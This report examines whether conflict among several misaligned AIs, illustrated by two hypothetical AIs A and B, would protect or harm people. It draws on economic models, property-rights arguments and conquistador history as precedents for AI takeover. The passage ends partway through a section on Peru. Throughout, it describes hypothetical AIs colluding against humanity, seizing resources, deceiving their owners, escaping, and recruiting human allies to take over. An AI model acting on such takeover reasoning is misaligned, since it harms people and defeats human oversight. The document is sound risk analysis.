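# How conflict among misaligned AI systems could harm people

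## The question and the terms it uses

Conflict among misaligned AI systems could endanger people if several powerful AIs exist at once, with goals that differ from one another's and from people's. AI safety researchers have mostly considered a single system escaping human control. A common reply is that many companies and states will build AIs, and that AIs with different goals will check one another, so that none can harm humanity. The question is whether this would protect people, and especially whether they could be seriously harmed even if the AIs never unite against them.

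Several writers have defended this hope. In *Plural AI Can Make Us Safer*, the technologist Ramez Naam (2026) argues for many competing models in many hands and wants the whole field to have its AIs check one another. In *Artificial Intelligence*, the astrophysicist and novelist David Brin (2024) suggested giving AIs separate identities and setting them against each other on people's behalf, as clients do with lawyers. The Foresight Institute book *Gaming the Future* predicts that a variety of AIs will reproduce the checks and balances of the US constitution, according to Bayesian Investor's *Cooperation with and between AGIs* (2022).

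These writers describe something more orderly than plain rivalry. A lawyer, for example, answers to a client and argues in front of a judge. Brin (2026), in *Contemplating Artificial Intelligence*, accepts that someone has to write the rules, because competition without them soon collapses. Naam would reconsider if convinced that a single AI model could pose a real risk of extinction. The harder case is one in which very capable AIs each pursue their own goal, with no client, judge or other authority over them.

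### Terms

A misaligned AI is an AI system whose goals differ from what its makers, or people in general, want. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) distinguishes several uses of the word, and for the debate about AI takeover it defines a misaligned system as one that optimises for undesirable effects in the real world. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) recounts an example from a video game. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin at the end of the level, and rewarded it only when it got the coin. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the end of the level anyway. It had learned the wrong goal even though the researchers rewarded the right thing, because the two goals led to the same behaviour during training.

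"Goal" here does not imply feelings. Holden Karnofsky illustrates this with the chess computer Deep Blue in *Why Would AI "Aim" To Defeat Humanity?*, an essay on the blog Cold Takes. Deep Blue aims at checkmate in the sense that it works out which moves lead there and makes them. An AI could pursue a harmful goal in the same way without being conscious. How likely such systems are is disputed. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) reports that Rose Hadshar's 2023 review of the evidence found no basis for extreme confidence in either direction about the danger from misaligned AIs that seek power.

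A superintelligence is an AI far more capable than people at nearly all mental work. It would outdo the best scientists, generals and negotiators at their own jobs. A program that beats every chess grandmaster does not qualify if it can only play chess. Segal writes in *The AI Balance of Power*, an article for the Council on Foreign Relations, that superintelligence could arrive in three to five years if AI keeps improving predictably with scale, but that this is not a given.

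A multipolar world is one with several AIs of comparable power, none able to rule the rest. The AI industry is a mild version of this. Cotra (2026), in *Could a company overpower nations?*, observed in June that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had all been within a few months of one another in capability. In a fully multipolar world, the systems that run armies, factories and power grids would be as closely matched. A single AI in such a world could consist of several programs. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional AGI Safety*, argue that general intelligence may first appear in a network of narrower agents that pass tasks to one another, some of them perhaps copies of a single model. This report counts such a network as one AI if it pursues one goal.

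Rival AIs are AIs whose goals cannot all be met and which act against one another. AIs can have different goals without being rivals. For example, an AI that needs only an hour on one computer to finish its task has little reason for conflict with others. But if one AI aims to cover a desert with solar panels and another aims to strip-mine the same desert, they cannot both fully succeed, and they become rivals once they start to obstruct each other.

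A settlement is a deal in which rivals divide what they want without fighting. The two AIs in the desert might agree that one takes the north and the other the south. A settlement does not require the AIs to consult the people who live there.

### Uniting, fighting or coexisting

AIs with different goals might unite against people. Cotra suggests that if the AIs running the American and Chinese militaries were both severely misaligned, they might cooperate to disempower both governments. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long written about AI risk, has a similar worry. Bayesian Investor summarises it as a fear that many AIs would cooperate well enough to function as one, leaving people facing something like an unchecked government.

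They might instead coexist under rules. Tomašev and colleagues propose that AI agents trade with each other inside a virtual market, cut off from the open internet and from real financial systems, with audits, reputation scores and human oversight. *AI rights for human safety* proposes letting AIs make contracts, own property and sue for damages, so that both they and people gain more from trade than from war. In *High-level hopes for AI alignment*, on Cold Takes, Karnofsky considers having people use some AIs to criticise, supervise and even rewrite others. All of these arrangements need somebody to enforce the rules when a powerful AI would benefit from breaking them.

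Misaligned AIs might fight one another. This report covers such fighting and rivalry that stops short of it, such as sabotage, threats, arms build-ups and races for energy or land. Rivalry can also take milder forms. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) models a superintelligence that has to compete with rivals for what humans produce.

AIs could move between these cases, uniting for a while and fighting later, or fighting and then settling. The cases are also hard to model. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) raises the possibility that people might play AIs off against each other in a "balance of power" strategy. But it acknowledges that such interactions are hard to formalise, and it proves its main results for one AI facing one human authority.

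### Two AIs on one planet

This report uses a simple example throughout. Two equally strong AIs, A and B, share a planet with people, and neither was built to protect them. Their makers tried to give them harmless goals but failed. Training left A with the goal of storing as many records of human approval as it can, genuine or forged, and B with the goal of enlarging a network of automated factories. Both need land, electricity and computer chips, so they cannot both fully achieve their goals.

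Part of the hope is sound in this example. If A tried to take over the world, B would have a strong reason to resist, because A would turn the factories into data centres if it ruled alone. With equal strength on both sides, B might well succeed. Bengio and colleagues point out that peace between two parties is stable when both know they could destroy each other, as with two countries that hold nuclear weapons.

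However, that kind of balance is between A and B, and does not include the people on the planet. For the hope to work, B's resistance must also block whatever A might do that hurts people, and B has a reason to resist only where A's actions harm B's interests. B will object if A diverts a river that cools B's factories, but may lose nothing if only farmers use the river. The hope therefore depends on how often B's interests coincide with the farmers'.

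Some of the example's simplifications favour the hope. If A were much stronger than B, A could rule alone, and there would be no balance between them. The example also leaves out the possibility of a third AI that helps people. Bengio and colleagues consider a world with both hostile and human-controlled superintelligences, but they doubt that the human-controlled ones would guarantee safety, because some attacks are much easier to launch than to stop. Even with help from friendly AIs, people might need months or years to test and manufacture a vaccine against an engineered virus.

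### Karnofsky's question

In an appendix to the essay that uses Deep Blue, Karnofsky asks whether many AIs with different goals could balance each other out, preventing any one of them from defeating humanity. He thinks this is possible but writes that "counting on it would make me very nervous". One reason is that AIs from different developers might end up with much the same aims, because the developers use similar training methods. If those methods tend to produce AIs that seek digital tokens of human approval, many AIs would share that dangerous aim. The other reason is that AIs with different aims might still work together to defeat humanity, then fight over the world or make a deal to divide it. Karnofsky suspects that AIs would find it easier to make deals with each other than with people.

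Karnofsky's earlier Cold Takes post, *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, grants that a balance of power is a reasonable answer to many frightening stories about military technology. But he argues that if AIs are willing to coordinate against people, what matters is their total number and resources compared with those of humans. He estimates that if an AI able to do any job a person can do remotely arrives around 2036, the computing power used to train it could then run several hundred million copies for about a year. That many copies would equal roughly 5 to 10 percent of the world's working-age population, and they could earn money to rent more computing power. On this argument, the danger does not depend on superintelligence.

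These answers all depend on the AIs acting together. Karnofsky mentions AIs fighting over the world, but only after people have lost it. That leaves open the case in which A and B never coordinate, each is the other's main obstacle from the beginning, and people are still living on the planet while they fight. Someone who doubts that AIs could cooperate might accept everything Karnofsky says about coordination and still expect rivalry to keep people safe.

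Yudkowsky and Nate Soares give a shorter answer that does not depend on the AIs cooperating. In *What if there are lots of different AIs?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that a thousand AIs are no better than one if none of them has flourishing people among its goals. Their answer concerns the long-run outcome and leaves open how the rivalry itself would affect people before then.

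### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a report by more than forty researchers for the Cooperative AI Foundation, sorts the failures of groups of AIs into miscoordination, conflict and collusion.

Miscoordination means that agents with the same goal fail to work together. To demonstrate it, the researchers trained one language model on American driving rules, under which drivers pull over to the right for an emergency vehicle, and another on Indian rules, under which they pull over to the left. The two models failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations. Without this training, models failed in 2 of 40.

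Conflict means that agents with different goals fail to cooperate. Collusion is cooperation that people do not want, as when the pricing programs of competing firms learn to keep prices high. So A and B are colluding if they unite against people, and in conflict if they are at war with each other.

Hammond and colleagues say that agents have the same goal only if they win or lose together, as teammates do. Two players who each want the only prize are competitors, even if their wishes sound alike. This complicates Karnofsky's point about common aims. If similar training gave every AI the goal of raising its own approval count, the AIs could become rivals for the same electricity, with no particular loyalty to one another.

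They also use "conflict" more broadly than people do in everyday speech, to mean any outcome off the Pareto frontier among agents whose goals partly clash. The Pareto frontier is the set of outcomes from which nobody can gain unless somebody else loses. Overfishing a shared lake and going to war both count as conflict, because in each case all the parties could have done better.

Suppose the planet has 100 units of land, and A and B each value only land. If they fight, the war ruins 30 units and each has an even chance of taking the other 70, so each can expect 0.5 × 70 = 35. If they split the land equally, each gets 50. The war is worse for both, so it counts as conflict under this definition. The equal split lies on the frontier, so it does not count as conflict, even though it leaves people with no land.

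The outcome is still on the frontier if people are added to the calculation as a third party. With shares of 50, 50 and 0, people cannot gain a unit unless A or B gives one up. Hammond and colleagues need the definition to identify waste, which it does, but it does not depend on who gets what. A settlement between A and B could therefore end all conflict in this sense and still be a disaster for everyone else.

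People who live alongside A and B could come to harm by four routes:

- A and B attack each other, and the damage reaches people whom neither was aiming at, which is bystander harm.
- Each AI takes land, energy and materials as fast as it can to keep up with the other, and people lose what they need to live.
- One AI threatens people because its rival values or depends on them, or the two AIs trade people away as part of a settlement.
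- A and B each win over or take control of different states, firms and movements, and set human groups against one another.

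## The case that rivalry among AIs protects people

The most detailed defence of the hope that rivalry among AIs protects people comes from economics. In *Some economics of artificial superintelligence*, Henry Thompson considers an AI that is stronger than people, wants resources and gives human welfare no weight. Thompson argues that such an AI may still leave people enough to live on, so that it can keep taking a share of what they produce.

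Thompson's example is an AI that wants to make paperclips. It needs zinc, which people own, and it can either buy the zinc or steal it. The AI will buy if a government can credibly threaten to punish theft. The punishment has to leave the AI worse off than buying would, and carrying it out has to harm people less than the theft does. If cutting off the AI's electricity would also black out a city, for example, people might prefer to lose the zinc, and an AI that foresaw this would steal it.

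A superintelligence may be too strong for any government to punish. Thompson looks at three such situations: one where people can flee to a rival AI, one where they have nowhere to flee, and one where the AI meets people only once.

### When people can flee to a rival

Suppose people mine zinc in territory that B controls, and B's factories need it. A controls the territory next door. In each period, B can trade (pay the market price), skim (take part of the zinc without paying, but leave enough that the miners want to stay), or steal everything.

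The miners have an exit option, meaning they can move themselves or their work from one AI's reach to another's. Thompson assumes that if B ever steals everything, the miners permanently move part of their production to A's territory.

Let S be what B gains in the period when it steals everything, T what it gains in each period of skimming, and s what it gains in each period after the miners have moved, where S > T > s. B never trades, because it would have to pay and so would gain even less than s. It therefore has to choose between skimming forever and stealing everything once, then gaining s in each later period.

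The choice depends on B's discount factor, δ, a number between 0 and 1 that says how much B values the next period compared with this one. If δ is 0.9, a tonne of zinc in the next period is worth 0.9 tonnes now, and a tonne two periods away is worth 0.81. Added up over all future periods, skimming is worth T / (1 − δ), while stealing is worth S + δs / (1 − δ). B skims if the first sum is at least as large as the second. Multiplying both by (1 − δ) and rearranging gives Thompson's condition:

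δ × (S − s) ≥ S − T

The right side is the extra zinc B gets today by stealing instead of skimming. The left side is the drop in B's income once the miners have gone, discounted because it comes later.

If S = 10, T = 6 and s = 2, the condition becomes δ × 8 ≥ 4, so B skims when its discount factor is at least 0.5.

| B's discount factor | Value of skimming for ever | Value of stealing everything once |
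|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 8.6 | 10.9 |
| 0.5 | 12 | 12 |
| 0.9 | 60 | 28 |

Rivalry enters the formula through s. If nearly all the miners can leave, s might fall to 0, and the threshold drops to 0.4. If few can leave and s is 5, the threshold rises to 0.8. The easier it is for miners to leave, the less patience B needs to hold back.

However, the miners gain by moving only if A would take less from them than B does. Thompson assumes it would, perhaps because A has little use for zinc or is more benevolent. That is plausible here, since A wants data centres. But if both AIs would take everything the miners have, the miners gain nothing by moving, and B need not worry that they will leave. The argument also requires B to expect to keep its territory, because an AI that may soon lose its territory has less reason to protect later income.

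Thompson calls the result a "market for theft". It saves people from ruin, but they still lose part of what they make in every period and have no say in how much.

### When people cannot flee

People lose the exit option if they cannot move, if the AIs collude, or if one AI far outgrows the others. Drawing on the economist Mancur Olson's work on autocrats, Thompson argues that the AI would still have a reason for restraint. A ruler who can take whatever a population will ever produce has an "encompassing interest" in its output, and loses by impoverishing the population. The AI would therefore tax the zinc people mine, leaving them enough to make further mining worthwhile.

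The same formula applies, but T is now the tax and s is the little that people produce after the AI has stripped them. With the same numbers, the threshold is again 0.5. This result depends only on the AI's patience and on its wanting what people make, not on rivalry.

Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient, because it has no natural lifespan and can survive in backups. But a long life does not guarantee patience, since an AI could run for centuries with a goal, left over from training, of maximising the current quarter's output. Several researchers have suggested deliberately building AIs that care only about the near future, since these might be less inclined to seek power or resist shutdown. In Thompson's model this would backfire, because a powerful AI of that kind steals everything.

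Thompson uses comparative advantage to explain why a superintelligence would want zinc from human miners. This is the principle that two parties can gain from trade even if one of them is better at everything. Suppose that in an hour B could either refine 10 tonnes of zinc or design a machine worth 1,000 tonnes of zinc to it. B would give up far more than it gained by refining, so it does better to leave that work to people, however slow they are. But the principle does not guarantee that people earn enough to live on. Miners need food, water and land, and B might get more zinc by giving the same land to robots.

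Thompson also thinks the AI might limit itself by publishing a fixed tax schedule or a cap on its share, so that people would feel safe investing more. The model also covers the opposite extreme, slavery, in which a patient AI that owned people would provide food, healthcare and schooling wherever these raised output by more than they cost. Thompson presents this as a safeguard against pointless cruelty. It may be one, but it would not protect people who are too old or ill to work.

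### When the AI meets people only once

In Thompson's last situation, the AI gets a single chance to take from people, perhaps because many AIs have shaky claims to the same zinc. It has no later income to protect, so it will seize any surplus it finds. The people's best response is to make only what they need and offer to make more if the AI pays in advance.

The AI can then seize the little that exists, ignore the people and use its time elsewhere, or pay. Let E be the value to the AI of the zinc it buys, I the value of ignoring people, and β its discount factor for the wait between payment and delivery. The AI pays if β is at least I / E. With E = 5 and I = 3, the threshold is 0.6. An AI with a lower β ignores people, and they live at subsistence. If the AI pays, people deliver, because otherwise it would come back and take what they have.

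Thompson adapts this from the economist Peter Leeson's model of trade with bandits in precolonial west central Africa. The logic is that nobody can steal goods that do not exist yet. But the mine and the zinc in the ground already exist, so an AI with its own machines could take both and do without the miners.

Thompson concludes that an AI will confiscate everything only if people cannot punish it, people cannot leave, and the AI is impatient. For an AI that needs nothing from people and harms them only through side effects such as pollution, Thompson suggests paying it to pollute less. People would still have to find something it wants.

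### Checks and balances among many AIs

*Welcome New Players*, a chapter of the Foresight Institute's *Gaming the Future*, expects AIs to restrain one another, whereas Thompson expects them to restrain themselves to protect their income. The chapter describes civilisation as a framework in which people and institutions with different goals make requests of each other, and proposes to bring AIs into it. An AI that is a small player among many gains from this framework because it can trade for the work of all the others. It therefore has a reason to oppose any AI that tries to replace trade with force.

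The framers of the US constitution gave each official as little power as the job required and set institutions against one another, rather than trying to find rulers with good values. They accepted slower government in order to avoid tyranny. The chapter applies the same reasoning to AI, and argues that people need not worry about an AI's goals if it can pursue them only through voluntary dealings. An AI that wants more resources would then be no more dangerous than a company that wants more customers.

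If one state or company seemed about to build an AI that could rule the world, its rivals would have a reason to attack before it was finished, and several of them have nuclear weapons. They might attack even if such an AI were impossible, as long as they believed it could be built. The Foresight Institute therefore considers a spread of many AIs safer than a single dominant one, both while advanced AI is being developed and afterwards.

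According to the chapter, all this depends on no single entity becoming nearly as large as the rest of the world combined. An entity that large no longer needs the framework, and the expectation of voluntary dealing can collapse. A and B don't meet this condition even at the start, because each has about half of the power on the planet. The constitutional argument applies to a world with thousands of AIs, none of which could gain much by force. Even there, the AIs have to remain separate in practice. The chapter warns that AIs able to read one another's code might make binding commitments that people cannot match, and might use them to cooperate more effectively than people can.

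The US Constitution is also a mixed precedent for protecting people who had no part in making it. It restrained officials from the beginning, but it left slavery in place for more than seventy years. The institutions that checked one another were all accountable to free citizens, and enslaved people had no institution of their own.

### Property rights as protection against other AIs

AIs might also uphold people's rights to secure their own. In *Consider granting AIs freedom*, Barnett (2024) describes an AI of roughly human ability that wants as many paperclips as possible. Without legal rights, it has a reason to deceive its owners or escape. If it can own property and trade, it can earn money and buy paperclips openly. Theft or violence could get it imprisoned or shut down, which would stop it from making paperclips.

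That reasoning weakens once AIs are too strong for people to punish, so Barnett adds that today's strongest AI will be weak compared with its successors. It therefore has an interest in a rule against robbing the weak, much as working people have an interest in rules that protect the old. Barnett also argues that as people lose influence, they become easier to harm but AIs have less reason to harm them. He compares them with hunter-gatherers, who rarely obstruct anyone's plans today. The comparison is less reassuring for hunter-gatherers who live on land that loggers or miners want.

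Guive Assadi extends the argument in *The case for AI property rights* with the example of Alaska, where property is worth roughly $1 trillion. The other 49 states could amend the constitution, seize all of that property and easily win any war that followed. Assadi thinks they don't mainly because everyone else would wonder whose property would be taken next. People who expect to lose what they build stop building, so even those who seized the property would find little to buy.

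Assadi's historical evidence is War Communism, the Bolsheviks' attempt between 1918 and 1921 to abolish most private property and trade. In episode 48 of AXRP (2026), a podcast about AI risk, Assadi says industrial output fell by 80 percent, the grain harvest by 40 percent, and the population of Moscow and Petrograd by almost 60 percent. Russia was also fighting a civil war and had just left the First World War, so confiscation cannot explain the whole collapse. The Bolsheviks also seized property from people who were doing the country's work. Taking land from people who produced nothing might disrupt an AI economy much less.

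Daniel Filan, the podcast's host, presses this point, suggesting that AIs could agree to protect everyone who does useful work and rob everyone who does not. Assadi replies by describing an economy of weak, middling and strong AIs. The weak ones can see that they too will one day be obsolete but still hold the property they have saved, as people do now, so they would resist a rule that lets the strong rob the useless. The middling AIs can reason the same way about the strong ones, and the strong ones about AIs that do not exist yet.

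The reply works only if AIs expect better ones to replace them. If progress stopped, or if each AI could keep upgrading itself, the strongest would have no reason to fear replacement. The reply also fails if the AIs could adopt a different rule, such as one that protected all AIs and no people, because an obsolete AI would be safe under that rule too.

In Assadi's version, people would not have to work, because they could live on rents and dividends as long as they owned assets. *AI rights for human safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) relies more on human labour. It argues that under today's law people and AIs are in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, although both would be better off at peace. The paper proposes giving AIs legal rights to change those payoffs. According to Assadi, the proposal assumes that AIs would still want to hire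 people, for example to maintain data centres.

Critics doubt that AIs would include people in the rules they made for themselves. Yudkowsky and Soares point out in *Won't AIs need the rule of law?* that human societies have elaborate property law but never extended it to the dodo. In the comments on Barnett's essay, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argues that all the AIs could gain by agreeing to take everything people own, and that very capable AIs could probably coordinate on this. Barnett replies that even AIs that extorted people would create so much wealth that people could still retire comfortably.

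Assadi's answer draws on the history of conquest. The British did not confiscate all property in India, and some royal houses kept their lands until 1948. Assadi's clearest case of total dispossession is nineteenth-century Tasmania, where settlers suddenly met a society with far simpler technology and no authorities they could negotiate with. Assadi expects AIs, by contrast, to enter the human economy gradually and to depend on its laws by the time they could overthrow it. Amazon is much better organised than people who sell ice cream on the beach, but it does not rob them, because both are subject to the same legal system. But a state stronger than Amazon enforces that system. There is no such state above A and B. Each relies on its own weapons to keep its land, so neither loses much security if the other robs the farmers.

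Assadi says the argument fails if one AI rapidly overtakes everyone else, if AIs coordinate so well that they no longer need property rights, or if they settle on rights for AIs alone. At the start of 2026, Assadi estimated a 5 to 10 percent chance of a rapid jump in capability driven by AIs improving their own software.

### A coalition of partly aligned AIs

Training might produce a range of AIs, including some that, unlike those discussed so far, care about people to a degree. A reader who replied to *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* argues that these partly aligned AIs would coordinate with each other. They share at least some concern for people, which gives them a Schelling point, an outcome that parties can settle on without discussion because it stands out. Misaligned AIs have little in common because they want power for unrelated purposes.

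Suppose there are ten equally strong AIs. Four have different goals, but each would give up a little to keep people alive. The other six want unrelated things. The four can agree at once on protecting people, while the six have to negotiate over everything and may betray one another. The reader expects the six to form an alliance too, but only out of necessity, and thinks it would probably break up even if it won.

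A comment on *Multipolar AI is Underrated*, an essay from the Foresight Institute, suggests that people who could not control or defeat one superintelligence might still decide a conflict between two by choosing a side. Assadi likewise thinks alliances that mix people and AIs are as natural as an alliance of all AIs against all people. The comment also notes that having more AIs raises both the chance that at least one is well aligned and the chance that at least one is badly aligned.

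The main precedent for this case is the Second World War, in which the democracies defeated an Axis whose members had little in common. But the winning side included Stalin's Soviet Union, which the democracies accepted because they needed its army, despite not sharing its values. A partly aligned AI might likewise find a strong misaligned ally more useful than a weak human one, and make concessions that harm people in return for its help.

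The lesson of colonial history is also disputed. The essay compares people to a tribe trying to play two industrial nations off against each other, and predicts that the nations would make a deal without consulting the tribe. The reader objects that the colonial powers mostly fought one another, and that the choice of ally mattered, since the Cherokee fared much better than the Pequot or the Susquehannock. When pressed, the reader concedes that such peoples generally did not end up better off. In the 1830s, the United States drove most of the Cherokee from their land too.

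The strength of this argument depends on how many AIs care about people and how much. An AI that cares a little may protect people only when doing so barely interferes with its other goals.

### Staying small to avoid attack

The investor Albert Wenger suggests that fear alone might restrain AIs. *A Dark Forest of ASIs* (2025), a post on Wenger's blog Continuations, begins with nuclear deterrence, which Wenger says arose only because spies leaked the bomb's secrets to the Soviet Union. Wenger suggests that many superintelligences would deter one another in the same way.

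Wenger then goes further, with an idea from Liu Cixin's *Three-Body Problem* novels, in which civilisations in space keep silent because a stronger one might notice them and wipe them out. An AI in the same position might "stay dark" by gathering only enough resources to pursue its goal without attracting attention. This would leave more land, energy and materials for people, whether or not they produced anything the AI wanted.

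The two halves of the argument are in tension, because deterrence requires rivals to know that an AI can strike back, while hiding requires them not to know what it has. The United States and the Soviet Union also expanded their arsenals instead of staying small, each building tens of thousands of warheads, partly out of fear that the other would get ahead. Hiding makes sense for an AI if rivals attack whatever they can see and the AI could not survive the attack. If its rivals can already see it, as A and B can see each other, growing may be safer. Wenger describes the idea as only somewhat reassuring and accepts that the AIs might gang up on humanity instead.

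### What these arguments take for granted

Thompson's model and Salib and Goldstein's proposal both depend on people producing something that AIs want. *Gaming the Future* relies on comparative advantage once AIs outdo people at everything. If machines could do all the work more cheaply, S, T and s would shrink towards what people already own, and B would gain nothing by keeping the miners in business. Barnett and Assadi rely on what people own rather than what they produce, but ownership protects people only while AIs recognise their property titles. The coalition argument relies instead on some AIs caring about people.

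People also need to be able to move what they produce or withhold it. Programmers could perhaps take their work to another AI overnight, but farmers cannot take their fields, and a country's power stations stay where they are when its people leave. Withholding is no easier, because miners who refuse to produce a surplus have to stay united while the AI offers each of them a reward for giving in, and they have to survive on food they grow themselves.

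All of the arguments, including Wenger's, assume that people survive the rivalry. In Thompson's model, A and B compete for the miners, but none of the payoffs includes damage from fighting between the AIs, such as bombing the road between their territories or poisoning the river that runs through both. A patient AI with every reason to keep its miners alive could still lose them to a weapon it aimed at its rival.

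## The case that people lose whichever AI wins

Thompson's miners avoid ruin only because an AI wants their zinc. More generally, rivalry protects a third party only if at least one contender values, needs or fears it. Otherwise, no contender has a reason to defend the third party, and who wins makes little difference to it. Writers who expect people to lose whichever AI wins add the premise that misaligned superintelligences would not value, need or fear people.

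A and B would fit that premise once both had enough robots and weapons. A could forge all the records of approval it stores, and robots could run B's factories. A farmer would lose a field whichever AI won it, because A would build a data centre there and B would build a factory.

Nate Soares says on the podcast Clearer Thinking that if AIs did not care about people and used the world's resources for their own ends, people would tend to die as a side effect. This argument is weakest early on, while AIs still depend on people. Human staff at a data centre could cut an AI's power, and an AI without robots needs people to repair its machines. People could use this dependence to bargain with the AI, but only until it had replacements for them.

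The general principle is also a little too strong, because a contender can protect a third party by accident. Since 1953, two hostile armies have kept almost everyone out of the strip of land between North and South Korea, and rare cranes now spend the winter there, though neither army set out to help them. A and B might likewise both stay out of a valley because each would attack if the other entered, and farmers could keep living there as long as the stand-off lasted.

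### Animals in human wars

People who make this argument sometimes compare humanity to animals during human wars. Two countries may fight over a forest, but the deer in it have little stake in the result, because whichever government wins will log or preserve the forest according to what its own citizens want.

Wars have both helped and harmed animals. Fish stocks in the North Sea grew during the Second World War because most trawlers stopped fishing, and shrank once the trawlers came back. During Mozambique's civil war, from 1977 to 1992, soldiers and hunters killed more than 90 percent of the large mammals in Gorongosa National Park. The herds later recovered because conservationists valued them and paid for their protection, not because of who had won.

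But people, unlike animals, can negotiate, change sides or sabotage a power station. A closer precedent would be a conflict in which the weaker party had those options and lost anyway.

### The conquistadors

*Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (Kokotajlo, 2020) finds a precedent for AI takeover in the conquistadors, the Spanish and Portuguese adventurers who seized territory in the Americas and around the Indian Ocean in the early sixteenth century. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, was mainly answering people who thought an AI would need godlike powers to take over the world. He argues that small groups of conquistadors succeeded even though they had a tiny share of the world's resources, only moderately better technology and cunning than their opponents, and little knowledge of the places they invaded.

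The conquerors also fought one another. If they could do that and still conquer, a war between rival AIs would not necessarily save anyone else. Kokotajlo is not a historian and worked from Wikipedia articles, so the historical details need checking.

### The force sent to arrest Cortés

Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men. The governor of Cuba, Diego Velázquez, wanted him to explore and trade, but Cortés disobeyed and set out to conquer. Navarrete Linares (2020), in *El castillo de naipes de Hernán Cortés se derrumba*, describes him as an outlaw who risked a death sentence and falsely told native rulers that the king of Spain had sent him. That story let him stay for more than six months in Tenochtitlan, the Aztec capital, where he ruled largely through the emperor, Moctezuma.

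In April 1520, Pánfilo de Narváez landed on the coast with orders from Velázquez to arrest or kill Cortés. He had 600, 900 or 1,400 men, depending on the source, according to *La derrota de Narváez y la incorporación de sus hombres* (Martínez Martínez, 2020). Cortés marched against him with 266 Spaniards, according to *La expedición de Pánfilo de Narváez y la Batalla de Cempoala* (Brokmann, 2020). Narváez therefore had about two to five times as many men, which puts Kokotajlo's estimate of twice as many at the low end.

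For the Mexica, the people of Tenochtitlan, this was the kind of split that optimists about rival AIs hope for. Narváez announced that Cortés was a traitor and promised that Velázquez would withdraw the intruders from native lands. Moctezuma tried to use the split. *The Narváez Expedition* (Fitch, 2004) says that he played the two sides against each other, and *Cortés contra Narváez* (Cervera Obregón, 2020) adds that he at first kept the landing secret from Cortés.

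On 27 May, five weeks after Narváez landed, Cortés attacked his camp at night in heavy rain, seized the artillery and took him prisoner. Most of the defeated men then joined Cortés, who promised them gold. Velázquez had paid for the army to destroy Cortés, but it gave Cortés soldiers, horses and weapons he could not have obtained otherwise.

The Spanish quarrel did nearly ruin Cortés, because he had left only a small garrison in Tenochtitlan when he went to the coast, and the Mexica besieged it. He returned with a larger army, but on 30 June the Mexica drove him out of the city and killed a large part of that army. The split gave them a real chance, but they could not turn it into a lasting victory.

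A win for Narváez would probably not have saved them either. Brokmann recounts that Narváez had earlier commanded a massacre in Cuba, in which his men killed hundreds of people who had come peacefully to bring them food. His promise to leave would have meant little once he saw Tenochtitlan's gold. This is the episode's best evidence that it made little difference who won, although nobody can know what Narváez would have done.

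The comparison with AIs is less exact for the losing side. Narváez's men could change sides easily because they wanted gold, and Cortés could offer them more of it. Losing a battle to B would not make A start wanting factories. But B could capture and use A's chips and power stations, and so might still end the war stronger.

### Tlaxcala and the native armies

Cortés survived his flight from Tenochtitlan in June 1520 because Tlaxcala took him in. The archaeologist David Carballo explains in Oxford University Press's *Native conquistadors* (2021) that Tlaxcala was a rival state that had kept out of the Aztec empire for decades. Its warriors fought Cortés in September 1519 and then became his allies. Kokotajlo wrongly describes Tlaxcala as a city that was thinking about rebelling against the Aztecs, and wrongly dates the alliance to after the flight. After Cortés fled, the Aztecs tried to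 rally all the native states against the Spaniards. McCaa (1994) recounts in *Spanish and Nahuatl Views on Smallpox and Demographic Catastrophe* that Maxixcatzin, a Tlaxcalan ruler, persuaded his people to stay with Cortés.

By Kokotajlo's own figures, the army that attacked Tenochtitlan in 1521 contained about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 native warriors, so Spaniards made up at most slightly over 1 percent of it. In *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest*, Restall rejects the idea that a few Spaniards rapidly brought down great empires. Publishers Weekly's review of the book describes the conquest as in many respects a civil war between natives.

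Kokotajlo accepts the importance of these allies and makes it central to the June 2020 talk *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*. The talk describes military takeover as "a diplomatic process" in which a contender persuades people to obey by looking like a better bet than its rivals. On this model, each victory brings new allies for the next battle, so an AI would not have to start out stronger than everyone else combined. But the model also implies that the AI would need people's help, most of all at the beginning. *Cortés, AI Risk, and the Dynamics of Competing Conquerors* likewise suggests that the first AIs to attempt a conquest might need human collaborators.

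The Tlaxcalans were therefore a third party that a contender needed, and in return they kept partial self-government as an "Indian Republic" for the rest of the century. They also fought alongside the Spaniards as far away as Central America. Carballo's Oxford University Press article gives a reason they might have expected more. Native empires usually taxed the states they defeated but left their politics and religion alone, whereas Spain was beginning to rule its subjects directly.

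Kokotajlo's essay, by contrast, emphasises that the Spaniards later broke their treaties and took control of the whole region. This took much longer than the two years in which the essay says Cortés came to rule Mexico. A reader who commented on the talk points out that the Spaniards at first governed through native nobles and kept the existing systems of tribute and forced labour. Tlaxcala did have privileges, but the colonial system still exploited it.

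### Two civil wars in Peru

Francisco Pizarro entered the Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers. The emperor Atahualpa had just defeated his brother in a civil war over the succession. Pizarro invited him to a meeting, captured him in an ambush, gave orders through him for months and then killed him. Historians broadly agree with Kokotajlo that the Incas' divisions helped the Spaniards, who recruited allies from the factions. Those divisions also make Pizarro's success less surprising, because he did not face a united empire at full strength.

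The conquerors then fought their own civil war. Pizarro and his partner Diego de Almagro disagreed about who owned Cuzco, the Inca capital. According to Chronicles of America, Pizarro's territory ran 270 leagues south from a river, and it was unclear whether that included Cuzco. Py, in *Supervivencia medieval en los conflictos entre Pizarro y Almagro*, considers their feud the clearest example of how violent the rivalries between Spanish factions became. Almagro's captors garrotted him in 1538, according to World History Encyclopedia's *Diego de Almagro*. Almagro's followers murdered Pizarro three years later.

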